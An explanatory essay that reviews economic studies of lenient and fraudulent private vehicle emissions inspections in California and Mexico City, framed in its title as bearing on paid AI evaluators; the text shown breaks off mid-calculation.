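# Leniency and fraud among competing private vehicle emissions inspectors, and what the record implies for commercial AI evaluators

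## How emissions inspection works and why private garages do it

Vehicle emissions inspection is a periodic check that a car's pollution is still within legal limits. Many governments require cars to pass it to stay on the road, and many leave the testing to private businesses. The state licenses garages, known as stations, and writes the test procedure, but drivers choose and pay the station. Stations therefore have a commercial reason to please the people whose cars they judge. Since the 1990s economists have used test records from California, Mexico City, New York, Sweden and Chile to ask whether stations pass cars that should fail, and whether competition for customers makes them do so more often. The same question applies to AI, because companies that build AI models also pay outside organisations to test them.

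The case for inspection rests on how unevenly cars pollute. In the preamble to its inspection rule, printed in the Federal Register (1992), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the average car on the road emitted three to four times the new-car standard, and that 10 to 30 percent of cars caused most vehicle pollution. Drivers rarely know whether their car is one of them, because a car can drive normally with a broken emission control.

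### One old car

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) describes how vehicle emissions were inspected in New York State in the mid-2000s. The owner of a 1990 sedan, for example, would take it to a licensed station, most likely a repair shop, though some dealers and petrol stations also held licences. Because the car predated 1996, it would get a tailpipe test, which measures pollutants in the exhaust directly. The inspector would drive it onto a dynamometer, a treadmill-like set of rollers that makes the engine work as it would on the road, while an analyser sampled the exhaust.

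Tailpipe tests differ in how much load they put on the engine. The EPA's preferred test, the IM240, simulates 240 seconds of driving on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car drive in place. The equipment cost over $140,000 a lane, according to *Limited New Data on Inspection and Maintenance Program's Effectiveness* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Under the model programme in EPA's *Final I/M Regulation* (1996), a 1990 car passes the IM240 if it emits no more than 0.80 grams of hydrocarbons, 15 grams of carbon monoxide and 2.0 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The cheapest tests need no rollers and sample the exhaust of a stationary car. California uses a dynamometer test, which can measure nitrogen oxides, where the air is worst and a simpler idle test elsewhere, according to Knittel and Sandler's *The Welfare Impact of Second Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*.

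If the sedan passes, the driver has nothing more to do until the next inspection. If it fails, the driver must have it repaired, which may mean replacing a few engine seals or the catalytic converter, the costly device that cleans the exhaust. The driver must then have the car retested, and may take it to a different station. Some cars keep failing because the fault can't be fixed or the owner can't afford the repair. The federal Clean Air Act allows a waiver for these cars once the owner has spent at least $450 on emission-related repairs. New York's version is a one-year exemption, and the station must keep the repair receipts in case the motor vehicle department audits it. An owner who has already used the exemption can scrap the car or sell it into a region with weaker rules.

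Newer cars are tested through their on-board diagnostics (OBD), the computer system that monitors the engine and emission controls for faults. New York began testing cars of model year 1996 and later this way in 2004. When the system detects a fault, it lights the "check engine" lamp and stores a code. The inspector reads the stored codes and the system's status but does not measure the exhaust. After a repair, the owner must drive about 50 miles before the computer has finished its self-checks and the car is ready for a retest. For this reason, the EPA's *Amendments to Vehicle Inspection Maintenance Program Requirements* (2001), published in the Federal Register, set separate criteria for failing a car and for rejecting it, which means sending it away without a result. The federal regulations still include both types of test. A model programme in the eCFR, their online edition, pairs idle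 tests for cars up to model year 2000 with OBD checks for later ones.

An inspector can affect the result of a tailpipe test in many ways. Under the EPA's model standards, a light truck could emit 1.2 grams of hydrocarbons per mile and a car of the same age 0.80, so recording a car as a light truck raises its limit by half. The inspector also decides when to begin the test, and an engine pollutes heavily until it is warm. If he seats the probe badly, it draws in fresh air and dilutes the sample. For the simpler tests, the EPA required carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide together to make up at least 6 percent of the sample, but this catches only gross dilution. He must also check for missing parts such as the catalyst, and he can do so carelessly. A mechanic can also cheat outright by adjusting the engine just for the test without fixing the fault, or by putting the probe in another car's exhaust.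 The OBD test removes most of the opportunities to affect the result through handling, because the inspector collects a result that the car's own computer has already produced, but inspectors have found ways around that too.

### Who gains from a pass

A pass is worth the same to a driver whether or not it is correct. He needs the certificate, but he gains almost nothing from the repair required to earn it, since the car already runs and his own exhaust is a trivial part of the air he breathes. The EPA projected in 1992 that thorough programmes in the most polluted cities would cut vehicle emissions by 28 percent for an average of about $12.50 per vehicle per year, which is a good bargain for a city. But owners do not share that cost equally. Most pay only for a test, while a minority face a repair bill of hundreds of dollars and would therefore value a lenient inspector.

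The people who breathe the air have no part in the transaction. Faulty and poorly maintained cars can emit 2 to 17 times what their makers designed them to emit, according to EPA figures cited by GAO. Doctors link the resulting ozone and carbon monoxide to ailments ranging from sore throats to emphysema. Each car wrongly passed adds a little to this harm, which is spread over millions of people who could not trace it to a particular garage.

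A garage that both tests and repairs cars could profit from failing sound cars and selling their owners unnecessary work. It could also profit from passing dirty ones, because a satisfied driver comes back. Bennett and colleagues put the service and repair business of a returning customer at thousands of dollars a year, far more than an inspection fee. The EPA named another motive for leniency, which is that an inspector who fails a car his own garage recently repaired is admitting that the repair did not work. Only evidence can show which incentive is stronger, but the driver's freedom to retest elsewhere favors leniency, because a garage that fails a car to win the repair may lose both the repair and the customer.

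Bennett and colleagues use a standard economic model to describe this structure. The state is the principal, which wants clean cars but cannot inspect them all. It hires a supervisor, the station, to check the agent, the driver. The station and the driver can then make a side deal that the state cannot see. They don't need to exchange a bribe or even discuss it. The station can pass a car that should fail, and the driver can return later to buy new brakes.

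Regulators want lower emissions, but their priorities differ. The EPA is responsible for national air standards. A state government also answers to motorists who dislike queues and repair bills, and to the garages, which are numerous and local and which it must police on a limited budget. New Jersey audited each of its 35 test-only stations (stations that may not repair cars) twice a year, but it had far more garages and could only pick out suspicious cases among them.

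### Leniency, fraud and honest variation

Leniency means passing more vehicles than a correctly run test would, by any means, from giving a doubtful hose the benefit of the doubt to falsifying a reading. Fraud is leniency that knowingly breaks the test rules, with or without a bribe. The clearest example is recording another car's exhaust. The distinction matters less for air quality than for choosing remedies. Better instruments can leave less to an inspector's judgement, but a determined cheat will work around them.

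Some wrong results involve neither leniency nor fraud. Emissions vary with speed, load and engine temperature, so two careful inspectors can get different readings from the same car. *The Smog-Reduction Road* (Klein and Koskenoja 1996), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives figures for roadside sensors that read a car's exhaust as it drives past. On a single reading, a clean car had less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding the carbon monoxide cut-off, while a dirty car had a 66 percent chance of staying under it. Klein and Koskenoja were arguing for wider use of these sensors, so they had no motive to exaggerate the errors. A station test lasts longer and controls speed and load, so its results should vary less than roadside readings, though they will still vary somewhat.

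In principle, honest variation can be distinguished from leniency because it fails some sound cars as well as passing some faulty ones, whereas leniency only adds passes. Retests obscure this difference because owners contest failures but never passes. If a faulty car has a 30 percent chance of passing an honest test, and its owner tries up to three times without repairing it, the chance that it gets a certificate without anyone cheating is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. First tests are therefore better evidence about inspectors than final outcomes are.

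Even on first tests, a high pass rate (the share of inspections that end in a pass) doesn't show that an inspector is lenient unless we also know the condition of the cars. Suppose 10 of every 100 cars at a station in a prosperous suburb are faulty. The inspector catches all of them, so the pass rate is 90 percent. Across town, where the cars are older, 30 of every 100 are faulty and a lenient inspector passes 10 of those, so his pass rate is 80 percent. Auditors who chose the station with the higher pass rate would investigate the wrong one. Drivers' choices can make the error worse. If owners of failing cars seek out lenient inspectors, those inspectors test the worst cars, which lowers their pass rates and hides their leniency.

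A high pass rate can even count in a station's favour. EPA officials told GAO about Florida, where drivers could choose between test-only and test-and-repair sites. A contractor there had noticed that more of the cars inspected at test-only sites passed their first test the following year. The officials took this as a sign that test-only inspection worked, presumably because owners had repaired their cars properly the first time. But the difference might equally have arisen because drivers with better-kept cars preferred those sites. A study of leniency therefore has to compare cars of at least the same age, model and mileage, or find an event that changed the inspectors' incentives but not the cars. New Jersey officials used low failure rates only as one reason to send an undercover car.

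### A few centres or thousands of garages

American states have used two kinds of emissions inspection programme. In a centralised programme, the state or its contractor runs a small number of large sites that only test cars. In a decentralised programme, the state licenses private garages, which usually repair cars as well. Bennett and colleagues trace worries about fraud to the 1970s, when federal and state governments first debated whether to privatise testing. Advocates of private garages promised better service, lower costs and more choice for drivers. A garage is close to home and can test, repair and retest a car in one visit. A centralised programme can send drivers back and forth between the test site and a mechanic, which the EPA's rule-writers called the "ping-pong effect". California started its Smog Check programme in 1984, and by the mid-1990s it relied on about 9,000 private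 garages.

In 1990 Congress ordered stricter, "enhanced" inspection programmes for the places with the worst air. In November 1992 the EPA issued a rule that covered 83 areas in 23 states (counting the District of Columbia as one) and used emissions credits to steer them towards central testing. Each state had to submit a plan to cut emissions by a required amount, and the EPA credited each element of the plan with an estimated reduction. A state short of credits had to find the missing cuts elsewhere, for instance at factories and power plants, where cuts often cost more. A state without an adequate plan could lose federal highway money.

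The rule became notorious for discounting the credit given to test-and-repair networks, and EPA's copy of the text confirms the discount. The agency assumed that these networks earned 50 percent less credit than test-only networks for the tailpipe test and several other checks, and 75 percent less for three checks on smaller components. GAO reports that the loss over a whole programme was usually 35 to 45 percent. A state could claim a smaller discount if it proved that its garages did better, and the proof had to include undercover surveys of inspectors.

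The EPA treated a network of many private stations as equal to a centralised one, provided that the owners and employees stayed out of vehicle repair, parts and sales and did not steer drivers to particular mechanics. They were still allowed to sell refreshments. The agency distrusted the repair business and the regular customers who came with it. Its remedy still let drivers choose their station, and even a station that does no repairs depends on drivers who can go elsewhere next time.

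The evidence for a discount of one half was disputed. The EPA relied on audits, special studies and roadside surveys in which officials stopped cars and looked for disabled emission controls. Between 1978 and 1990 it had examined more than 62,000 vehicles in 40 states. A federal appeals court found this evidence ample in May 1994 and upheld the discount. That October, a RAND Corporation study for the California Senate found no empirical basis for separating testing from repair. A second California study found little difference between the two kinds of programme and judged both weaker than the EPA's model. The EPA rejected the methods of both studies. In Georgia, the researcher who led a study of Atlanta's mixed network thought a discount of 35 to 45 percent was more accurate. GAO reviewed this work in 1996 and found no clear consensus. It also found that the EPA had run no new audits or roadside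 surveys since 1992. Officials in nine states told GAO that they had made some checks of their own since then, but had not designed them to compare types of network, so the results could not show which type worked better. In some cases, including New Jersey's, officials had generally aimed their audits at problem stations.

Section 348 of U.S. Congress' *National Highway System Designation Act of 1995* (1995), which became law on 28 November, barred the EPA from requiring test-only IM240 programmes or automatically discounting a programme's emissions credits because it was decentralised or used test-and-repair garages. For up to 18 months, the agency had to accept the credits a state proposed if they were good-faith estimates. Final approval then depended on data from the programme in operation. The Act shifted the burden of proof but did not declare garages as good as central sites. In August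 1994, 19 of the 23 states had planned test-only networks. By December 1995 only nine still did, although some had dropped their plans before the Act, as the EPA relaxed its terms.

The discount stayed in the regulations until July 2000, when the EPA deleted it in a rule published in the Federal Register (2000). The National Automobile Dealers Association welcomed the change, which it had sought since before the 1992 rule. Missouri's environmental regulators accepted that the law required the change, but said they still thought test-and-repair programmes were prone to inaccuracy and fraud. The EPA kept the power to adjust a state's credit case by case, based on data. *Evaluating Vehicle Emissions I/M Programs*, a later report by a National Academies committee, found no rigorous comparison that showed whether testing fraud affected more vehicles under decentralised programmes.

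## How California's private inspectors helped cars pass in the 1990s

Private inspectors would fail too many cars if they cared most about the repair work that a failure brings, and California's garages had ample opportunity to do this. In the early 1990s, drivers in most of the state needed an emissions certificate every two years and whenever a car changed owners, and the inspector who failed a car was usually a mechanic who could also fix it. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) reports that over 90 percent of cars that failed were retested at the same station, usually on the same day.

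Thomas Hubbard's *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (1998) used records of individual smog inspections to show that California drivers were generally able to give stations and inspectors a reason to help their cars pass. Hubbard, an economist, had looked for the opposite behavior. Economists worry that doctors, mechanics and others who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure will exaggerate the problem.

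California's limit on repair costs might explain why stations did not fail many sound cars, but it can't explain why they would pass dirty ones. In 1992 the state's repair waivers applied above a cost of only $50 to $350, depending on the car's model year. A failure may therefore have earned a station less than it seems, but even a cheap repair brought in some income.

### Private stations against the state's own inspectors

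In a California inspection, the inspector measured the exhaust in an emission test and checked the physical condition of the emission controls in an underhood test. The state tried to limit his discretion through the analyser, whose software controlled much of the procedure and could detect whether the probe was in a tailpipe. Officials also sent undercover cars and cited the stations that passed them. But the inspector still controlled the car's warm-up and judged the condition of worn parts.

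Hubbard measured how much private inspectors helped cars pass by comparing their results with those of roadside inspections, in which state officials stopped about 2,500 vehicles a year at random. Drivers faced no penalty if their cars failed at the roadside, and they still had to visit a station when the next certificate fell due if their cars passed, so neither they nor the officials had a stake in the result. Similar cars failed much less often at private stations than at the roadside. Hubbard estimates that private inspectors' actions cut the failure rate from about 40 percent to about 20 percent.

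On those figures, stations passed half the cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues claim that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should fail, citing the 1998 study along with work on Mexico and New York. "Fraudulently" is too strong for the Californian evidence, because a gap between two failure rates could come from mechanics letting the engine run for ten minutes or from mechanics testing a different car.

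The estimate also assumes that the two groups of cars were in similar condition when tested, which may not be true. Drivers don't expect a roadside stop, but they know months ahead when their certificate will expire. They may tune the car the week before the inspection, and nobody could tell that from its age and make.

Later roadside tests had the same problem. Between 2000 and 2006, 19 percent of the cars that officials stopped failed a tailpipe check within a year of passing at a station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Widespread fraud' in California's smog test program*. When officials also inspected other parts of the pollution controls, the figure rose to 31 percent. Sherry Mehl, who ran the state's Bureau of Automotive Repair, called the results "appalling" but partly blamed people who manipulated their own cars to pass. Some cars had also had most of a year to deteriorate.

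Lasting repairs before the test, by contrast, are what the programme is meant to bring about. *Estimated Emission Reductions from California's Enhanced Smog Check Program*, an evaluation of the programme as it stood around 1999, counted maintenance and repairs before the inspection among the programme's benefits. If many owners also made such repairs in the early 1990s, some of Hubbard's 20 points came from cleaner cars rather than lenient inspectors.

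Roadside conditions seem less of a problem. A car that officials pull out of traffic already has a warm engine, so it should, if anything, test cleaner there than after waiting in a garage's yard. Day-to-day variation in a car's emissions should affect both kinds of inspection alike, unless the station's figures include repeated attempts.

Sierra Research's *Analysis of invalid emission testing in the California smog check program* compared the exhaust results that stations reported with measurements of the same vehicles at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, rather than with roadside tests. The station results appeared to be invalid for about 17.5 percent of the vehicles. Because the cars were the same, the objection that stations see better-prepared cars is much weaker here. But an invalid result is not always a wrong pass, so this figure is a reason to distrust station results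 but does not confirm Hubbard's estimate.

Poor training is another, more charitable explanation. John Grow, then chief of the Bureau of Automotive Repair, blamed it in the programme's early years. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Mechanics Fail on Smog Test, Study Finds* that incompetent mechanics were the biggest problem for consumers and that he didn't think many were crooks. An inspector who doesn't know what a missing part looks like will pass cars that should fail, so a low failure rate doesn't rule out poor training. But an incompetent inspector should overlook the same faults whoever pays for the repair.

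### Who pays for the repair and who keeps the customer

The one exception to private inspectors' leniency was at new-car dealers, where late-model cars were no less likely to fail than in the state's own inspections. Federal law required manufacturers to pay for emission-related repairs for five years or 50,000 miles, and the dealers did this work. Drivers of cars under warranty therefore had little reason to want a lenient test, and dealers had some reason to find a fault. In other cases, the driver would have had to pay for repairs, and inspectors helped him avoid this.

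Neither incompetence nor anything peculiar about roadside tests can easily explain this exception for cars under warranty, since both should affect those cars too. The exception is weaker evidence against preparation by owners, because a driver who won't have to pay for repairs has no reason to tune his car before the test. Preparation would therefore also produce a smaller gap for cars under warranty. Newer cars rarely fail, so leniency can't lower their failure rate by much. At the 13 dealers in Hubbard's later study, failure rates ranged from 2.8 to 11.9 percent.

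Chain stores such as Pep Boys and Sears failed similar cars far more often than independent garages or petrol stations did, on both parts of the inspection. Cars were also more likely to fail at stations with more inspectors.

Hubbard's explanation is that inspectors at these stations had less to gain from a satisfied customer. The owner of a one-man garage keeps all the future business that a pass brings in. An inspector who is one of ten might see a tenth of it, but if he passes an undercover car, he and his firm both receive citations. He would do better to free ride, letting his colleagues earn the station its reputation for passing cars. If every inspector reasons this way, the station becomes stricter, though nobody planned it.

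Owners have no obvious reason to prepare their cars more carefully for a small garage than for Sears, so this pattern fits the inspectors' incentives better than the drivers' habits. Chains may have attracted dirtier cars in some way the records did not capture, but owners of cars that might fail would more plausibly have looked for a lenient garage, which would have narrowed the difference. The amount of repair work that stations did on failed cars varied by station type in the same way, which suggests that the same incentives also affected repair bills.

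A nearby competitor made much less difference. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), a study of inspections in Chile, cites Hubbard's 1998 estimate that a car's average chance of passing rose from 78.4 to 80.2 percent when the station shared a nine-digit postal code with at least one competitor. That increase would remove about one failure in twelve, whereas the comparison with state inspections suggests that private stations removed half of all failures.

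But Hubbard's estimate compares stations that had a competitor very close by with stations whose competitors were a little farther away, not with monopolies. California has more than 3.4 million nine-digit postal codes, so each covers a very small area, and a station that is alone in its code may have a rival across the road. For this reason, Barahona and colleagues do not find the small effect surprising.

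### What drivers did after a failure

The 1998 study showed that drivers' interests influenced inspectors, but it didn't show how. Hubbard's follow-up, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2002, looked at where drivers went for their next inspection. He used the first inspections of 7,519 vehicles at 29 stations in northern Fresno between late August and mid-November 1992. The stations were in a commercial strip about three miles long and one mile wide, and each had a competitor within half a mile. Hubbard telephoned them for their prices, which ranged from $19.76 to $65. The average inspection cost $29.27.

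He then used vehicle identification numbers to find the same cars in the state's records for August to November 1990. A sale restarts the two-year inspection cycle, so a car that appeared in both periods nearly always had the same owner. He matched 2,704 cars, and 1,286 of them had visited one of the 29 stations in 1990.

Among drivers who had passed at one of these stations, 71.7 percent chose it again in 1992, compared with 55.9 percent of those who had failed. Both figures overstate loyalty because the sample leaves out people who had switched to stations outside the strip. Drivers who had failed both parts of the inspection were the least likely to return, at 38 percent, but there were only 21 of them.

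After adjusting for price, type of station and other influences, Hubbard estimated that the average driver had a 70 percent chance of returning to a station after a pass and a 54 percent chance after a failure. The ratio of these estimates is the source of the study's best-known finding, that drivers were about 30 percent more likely to return to a station that had passed them. The abstract of the published version of *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* also gives the 30 percent figure. Bennett and colleagues later found that stations in New York also lost business when they failed customers, and lost more where competitors were near.

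Drivers may also have switched stations because a failed test showed them that their cars were dirty, and not because the station was strict. A failure did predict later failure. Of the matched cars that failed in 1990, 41.8 percent failed in 1992, compared with 16.0 percent of those that had passed in 1990. Among cars of the same age and make, a gap of 12 to 14 points remained. A driver who learns that his car is dirty might leave an expensive dealer for a garage that is used to old cars, even if he thinks the dealer treated him fairly.

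Hubbard tested this by looking at where drivers went when they switched stations. If they wanted a station better suited to a dirty car, drivers who left after failing should have chosen different stations from those who left after passing, especially ones that tested many old cars. He found no sign of this, but the test could have missed a modest effect. Only about 290 of the drivers who had failed somewhere in Fresno County in 1990 had switched stations by 1992, and their choices were spread over 29 stations.

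He also considered whether people who move often, and so change stations anyway, drive dirtier cars. He found no support for this in the records. If anything, cars last inspected outside the county were slightly more likely to pass than those of established residents.

Some drivers may have left because they resented the repair bill rather than because they thought the inspector was strict. This hardly matters for the station's incentives, since it lost a customer because of the failure either way, but it does change the answer to the puzzle about repairs. A station that failed a car nearly always kept the driver for the retest, and it probably sold him the repair too. The failure hurt its business two years later, when he was more likely to go somewhere else.

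### From drivers' choices to dollars

To put a value on this loss, Hubbard modelled each driver as choosing among the 29 stations. A driver wants to keep down the total cost of getting a pass, which includes the inspection fee, the time and travel, and the likely cost of repairs if the car fails. Hubbard could not observe what drivers expected to pay for repairs, so he inferred it from the stations they chose. In simplified form, he estimated the appeal of a station to a driver as

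−0.035 × price in dollars + 1.900 if the driver used the station last time + a further 0.788 if the car passed there − 1.643 × the station's failure rate

with further terms for the type of station, the age of the car, warranties and the driver's personal taste. The higher a station scores relative to the others, the more likely the driver is to choose it.

Dividing the scores by the effect of a one-dollar difference in price converts them into dollars. A station that had failed a driver on his last visit would have had to charge him about $22 less (0.788 ÷ 0.035) to be as attractive as if it had passed him, when an average inspection cost only $29. A failure rate ten percentage points higher deterred drivers as much as a price $4.67 higher.

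Hubbard estimated that when an independent garage's failure rate rises, demand for its inspections eventually falls by roughly the same percentage. Suppose a garage inspects 60 cars a month and fails 10 of them. If it starts to fail 11, its failure rate rises by a tenth, so it would eventually lose about a tenth of its customers, or six inspections a month.

His average was 5.6 lost inspections a month for independent garages, 2.4 for petrol stations and 1.7 for new-car dealers. He had already reported the figure for independent garages in a 1997 working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*. Across all 29 stations, failing one more car every month reduced inspection revenue by an average of $97.69 a month in the long run, more than the revenue from three average inspections.

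The loss of profit is smaller, because a station that does fewer inspections also has lower costs. Hubbard had no data on costs, so he assumed that each station already charged its most profitable price. At that price, the extra money from a small increase only offsets the profit lost on customers who leave. One extra failure among 100 customers drives away as many people as a price increase of about 47 cents would. That increase would bring in about $47 from 100 customers, so the profit lost on those who leave must also be about $47. A station that fails one more car loses the same profit without the extra money to offset it. The exact figure is $46.71 a month, and the method makes it the same for every station.

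The assumption about prices is doubtful for the largest station, a tune-up shop that did a quarter of the inspections. Its customers appeared to care so little about price that it could have increased its profit by charging more. Taken literally, the assumption implies that each inspection cost the shop minus $23.

Both dollar figures also depend on the estimated response to failure rates, which is much less certain than the finding about returning customers. With only 29 stations, Hubbard couldn't easily separate the effect of a low failure rate from other things drivers might like about a station, such as free retests. When he used a method that addressed this problem, the effect kept its sign but became far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Among petrol stations, those with higher failure rates attracted more customers, other things equal. The effect of a driver's own last result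 was much more robust, at 0.67 instead of 0.79. It would be reasonable to trust that stations lost customers by failing cars, but to treat $97.69 and $46.71 as rough magnitudes.

The figures cover only inspections, not the oil changes and brake jobs a station also loses when a customer leaves, so the full loss was probably larger. They also leave out what the station earns by repairing the failed car. Hubbard thought $46.71 was within the range of what stations typically earned from emission repairs on one more failing car. If he was right, the puzzle about repairs has a fairly simple solution, which is that a station does best to help cars pass until the profit from repairing one more failed car equals the business it would lose by failing that car. It will still fail some cars, but fewer than an honest test would.

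### How drivers could respond to a rate they never saw

California's regulators did not publish stations' failure rates, so drivers could not look up which stations were lenient. But they could remember how their own cars had done and ask neighbours or colleagues. Hubbard believed that drivers combined this limited information with a strong suspicion that stations differed a great deal.

The 1997 working paper turned this idea into a formal model. Drivers in Fresno chose stations as if they began by assuming that their chance of failing at an unfamiliar one could be anything from 0 to 60 percent, and then learned from two or three results at each station. Such a driver would start by expecting a 30 percent chance of failing. Hearing of a single pass should lower his estimate to about 26 percent, while hearing of a single failure should raise it to 40 percent. A customer who thought all stations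 were much alike would blame the same failure on his car and come back.

Suspicion matters more when drivers can easily change stations, and in north Fresno a competitor was always within half a mile. *Three essays in program evaluation* (2009), a dissertation on Atlanta's inspection programme, found that drivers there did not travel an extra mile to reach stations with lower failure rates. Both findings can hold if drivers will travel a short distance for a more lenient inspector but not an extra mile. Still, the Atlanta result is a reason not to assume that drivers everywhere were as responsive as those Hubbard studied in north Fresno.

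Drivers who had moved to the county within the past two years responded to failure rates about as strongly as established residents did. Hubbard suggested that news about stations spread quickly, or that residents gave little weight to old experiences. Drivers might also have noticed some visible sign of leniency, but Hubbard saw nothing obvious when he visited every inspection station in Fresno. A station that advertised its leniency would have attracted regulators' attention.

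### Why nobody had to offer a bribe

Most stations based part of a mechanic's pay on the work he completed, so an inspector gained from repeat business and had reason to help a car pass even without a deal with the driver. The driver might not even know he had been helped. The driver would return two years later because the last visit had been easy, and he might send a friend in the meantime.

Stations seem to have rarely made open deals with drivers. A station could in theory have charged only drivers whose cars passed, but that would have invited scrutiny. Very few stations in California offered such terms, and none of the 29 in Fresno did.

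Hubbard also looked for an unspoken bargain in which drivers reward a pass with loyalty and stations treat each customer according to his past behaviour. Under such a bargain, a station might be stricter with a driver who came back after a failure, because he had shown that he would tolerate it. Stations did not appear to do this. Cars that returned to the same station failed nearly six percentage points less often than cars that had switched, whether or not they had passed in 1990. This may be because regular customers kept their cars in better condition or because stations favoured them.

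Some Californian drivers may still have paid bribes, since inspection records would not show them. But an investigator who looked only for bribes would miss the leniency that repeat business encourages. Bennett and colleagues report that the Bureau of Automotive Repair, drawing on its own enforcement cases, wrote in 2011 that some stations appeared to be passing cars improperly to win their customers' loyalty.

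## Bribes and borrowed emissions readings in Mexico City

California stations seem to have helped cars pass without asking for money, but in Mexico City some drivers paid bribes to pass. In 2002 undercover newspaper reporters took a car that exceeded the emission limits to seven randomly chosen stations, and six sold them a certificate for a "tip" of $5 to $40. The economist Paulina Oliva (2012) recounts this episode in a draft of *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, then uses the city's test records to estimate how common such payments were.

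By then, the city had taken testing away from businesses that repair cars, as the EPA had urged American states to do. Its experience is therefore evidence on whether separating testing from repair is enough.

### The switch to large test-only stations

Mexico City's inspection network grew from 16 stations in 1988 to 795 in 1990, when it could inspect about 2.7 million vehicles, according to Ugalde's history of the programme, *La verificación vehicular en la Ciudad de México* (2020). From 1990, every vehicle in the metropolitan area had to pass a test twice a year.

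The authorities then moved towards fewer and larger sites. In 1993 they introduced "macrocentres" with better analysers. Between 1995 and 1997 the Federal District (the city proper) and the neighbouring State of Mexico invited businesses to bid for licences. Bidders had to provide fixed premises, computerised equipment, video cameras and electronic vehicle counters. In 2003 the Federal District had 80 stations, and private firms owned all but three.

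In the World Bank's *Emission Control* (2001), a short note for other governments, Kojima and Bacon called the programme one of the most successful in a developing country. They wrote that it had suffered from widespread evasion but "now operates well" through private, high-volume, test-only stations.

In theory, the new system was hard to cheat. A computer read the exhaust directly, so the technician could not type in a reading, and the result stayed hidden from the technician until the certificate was printed. The environment ministry made unannounced visits, and anyone could watch the video from the stations. The government also fixed the price of a test at 175 pesos, about $16, so no station could attract drivers by charging less.

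But *Evaluation of the Vehicle Inspection/Maintenance Program in the Metropolitan Area (2003)* compared laboratory tests of 108 cars with their official certificates and found large differences. Audits of the test-only stations also found poorly maintained analysers and dynamometers. A neglected analyser can give a wrong reading without a bribe, so the laboratory comparison alone could not show how much fraud there was.

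### How a donor car works

The computer protected the exhaust reading from tampering, but technicians still entered the plate number, model year and other details by hand, so they could record one car's reading under another car's registration. When a customer paid a bribe, the technician found a clean car among those already at the station. He tested it once for its own certificate, then took a second reading from it and entered the briber's registration. The computer printed a valid certificate, based on a real exhaust reading, for a car that might never have been tested.

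Mexicans call the clean car an *auto madrina*, or godmother car, and Oliva calls it a donor car. Her account of the method comes from anecdotes and interviews with mechanics. Mechanics had previously adjusted engines so that dirty cars would pass, but in 2002 the ministry began to check additional gases that reveal such tampering. Tampering could also badly damage cars with computerised engines. Oliva concluded that by 2003 tampering was no longer the main way to cheat.

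This may partly reconcile her findings with the World Bank's praise. Kojima and Bacon were comparing the programme with its own past and with those in other developing countries, and it could be much better than before and still have a lot of fraud. Inspectors had also found another way to cheat after regulators closed off one method.

### Finding donor cars in the records

A donor car leaves a trace because two readings of one car usually resemble each other more than readings of two different cars do. Here is an invented run of six records from a single test lane, with hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in parts per million:

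| Order | Registered car | Typical hydrocarbons for such a car | Recorded hydrocarbons | Recorded nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1999, 1.6 litres | 50 | 62 | 410 |
| 2 | 2001, 1.4 litres | 40 | 18 | 120 |
| 3 | 1984, 2.2 litres | 180 | 21 | 126 |
| 4 | 1987, 5.0 litres | 170 | 19 | 118 |
| 5 | 1991, 1.8 litres | 130 | 143 | 890 |
| 6 | 1996, 1.6 litres | 60 | 55 | 380 |

The second car looks like a donor. The two old cars tested after it should emit far more hydrocarbons, but their hydrocarbon readings are almost identical to its own, and their nitrogen oxide readings match too. One old car in excellent condition might produce readings like these, but two in a row are much less likely to match the car before them on both pollutants.

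A regulator could not convict a station on three records, but Oliva had data on every test and retest of 1.6 million vehicles in the Federal District in 2003. For each station she estimated an equation that, in simplified form, was

this car's reading = γ × the previous car's reading in the same lane + the effect of this car's own characteristics + chance

At an honest station γ should be about zero, because once we know a car's age, make, engine size and mileage, the previous car's readings should not help us predict its emissions. If technicians often reuse a clean car's exhaust, γ will be positive. She estimated the equation jointly for hydrocarbons, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and oxygen. She used a random sample of the same size from each station so that large stations would not look more suspicious just because they had more data.

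The test rejected the hypothesis of honest behaviour at 63 of the 80 stations. It used the conventional 5 percent threshold, so if every station had been honest, chance should have produced about four rejections.

Consecutive readings in a lane might be alike for innocent reasons. A firm might bring in several vans that the same mechanic looks after, or the lane's analyser might read low all week. Oliva controlled for each lane's usual level and for the time of day and week. She also included readings taken in neighbouring lanes at about the same time. Cars that arrive together normally spread out across lanes, so a fleet of similar vans should affect those readings too.

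An analyser that drifted out of calibration could still have made honest readings look suspicious, especially given what the audits had found about maintenance. A second test addressed most of this problem by comparing the actual order of the records with random reorderings, while allowing for innocent similarities among readings from the same lane and the same quarter of the working day. Slow drift would make all the readings in a shift similar, but it would not make consecutive readings especially similar. The second test found suspicious patterns at 75 stations, more than the first had.

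Two further checks also suggest that technicians tested one car in place of others. Readings taken less than five minutes apart resembled each other more than readings taken 15 to 20 minutes apart, as one would expect if the technician had left the same car connected. A car's model year predicted its emissions less well at the more suspicious stations, where more readings would have been filed under the wrong car. Air temperature, which affects the readings of whichever car is actually tested, did not lose predictive power at those stations.

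A technician could evade the main test by keeping his own clean car at the station and using it for one briber at a time, because the car's own reading would then not appear next to the false one. Oliva had heard that this was uncommon. The test also doesn't show which drivers cheated or how many did. The 63 stations could include one that took bribes in a tenth of its emissions tests and another that took them in a third.

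### From suspicious stations to bribing owners

To estimate how many cars passed by cheating, Oliva first estimated how many would have passed honestly. She sorted the stations into ten groups by the strength of the evidence against them and treated the least suspicious group as honest. She used that group's records to estimate the chance that a car of a given age, make and engine would pass, then used those estimates to predict pass rates at the other stations. Stations with medium to strong evidence of cheating had pass rates up to six percentage points higher than predicted.

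She also gives a rough calculation that shows where the estimate of cheating comes from. The observed pass rate was 78.6 percent, while at the honest stations it was 75.9 percent. If every briber passes and everyone else passes at the honest rate, the share of bribers *c* must satisfy

78.6 = 100*c* + 75.9(1 − *c*)

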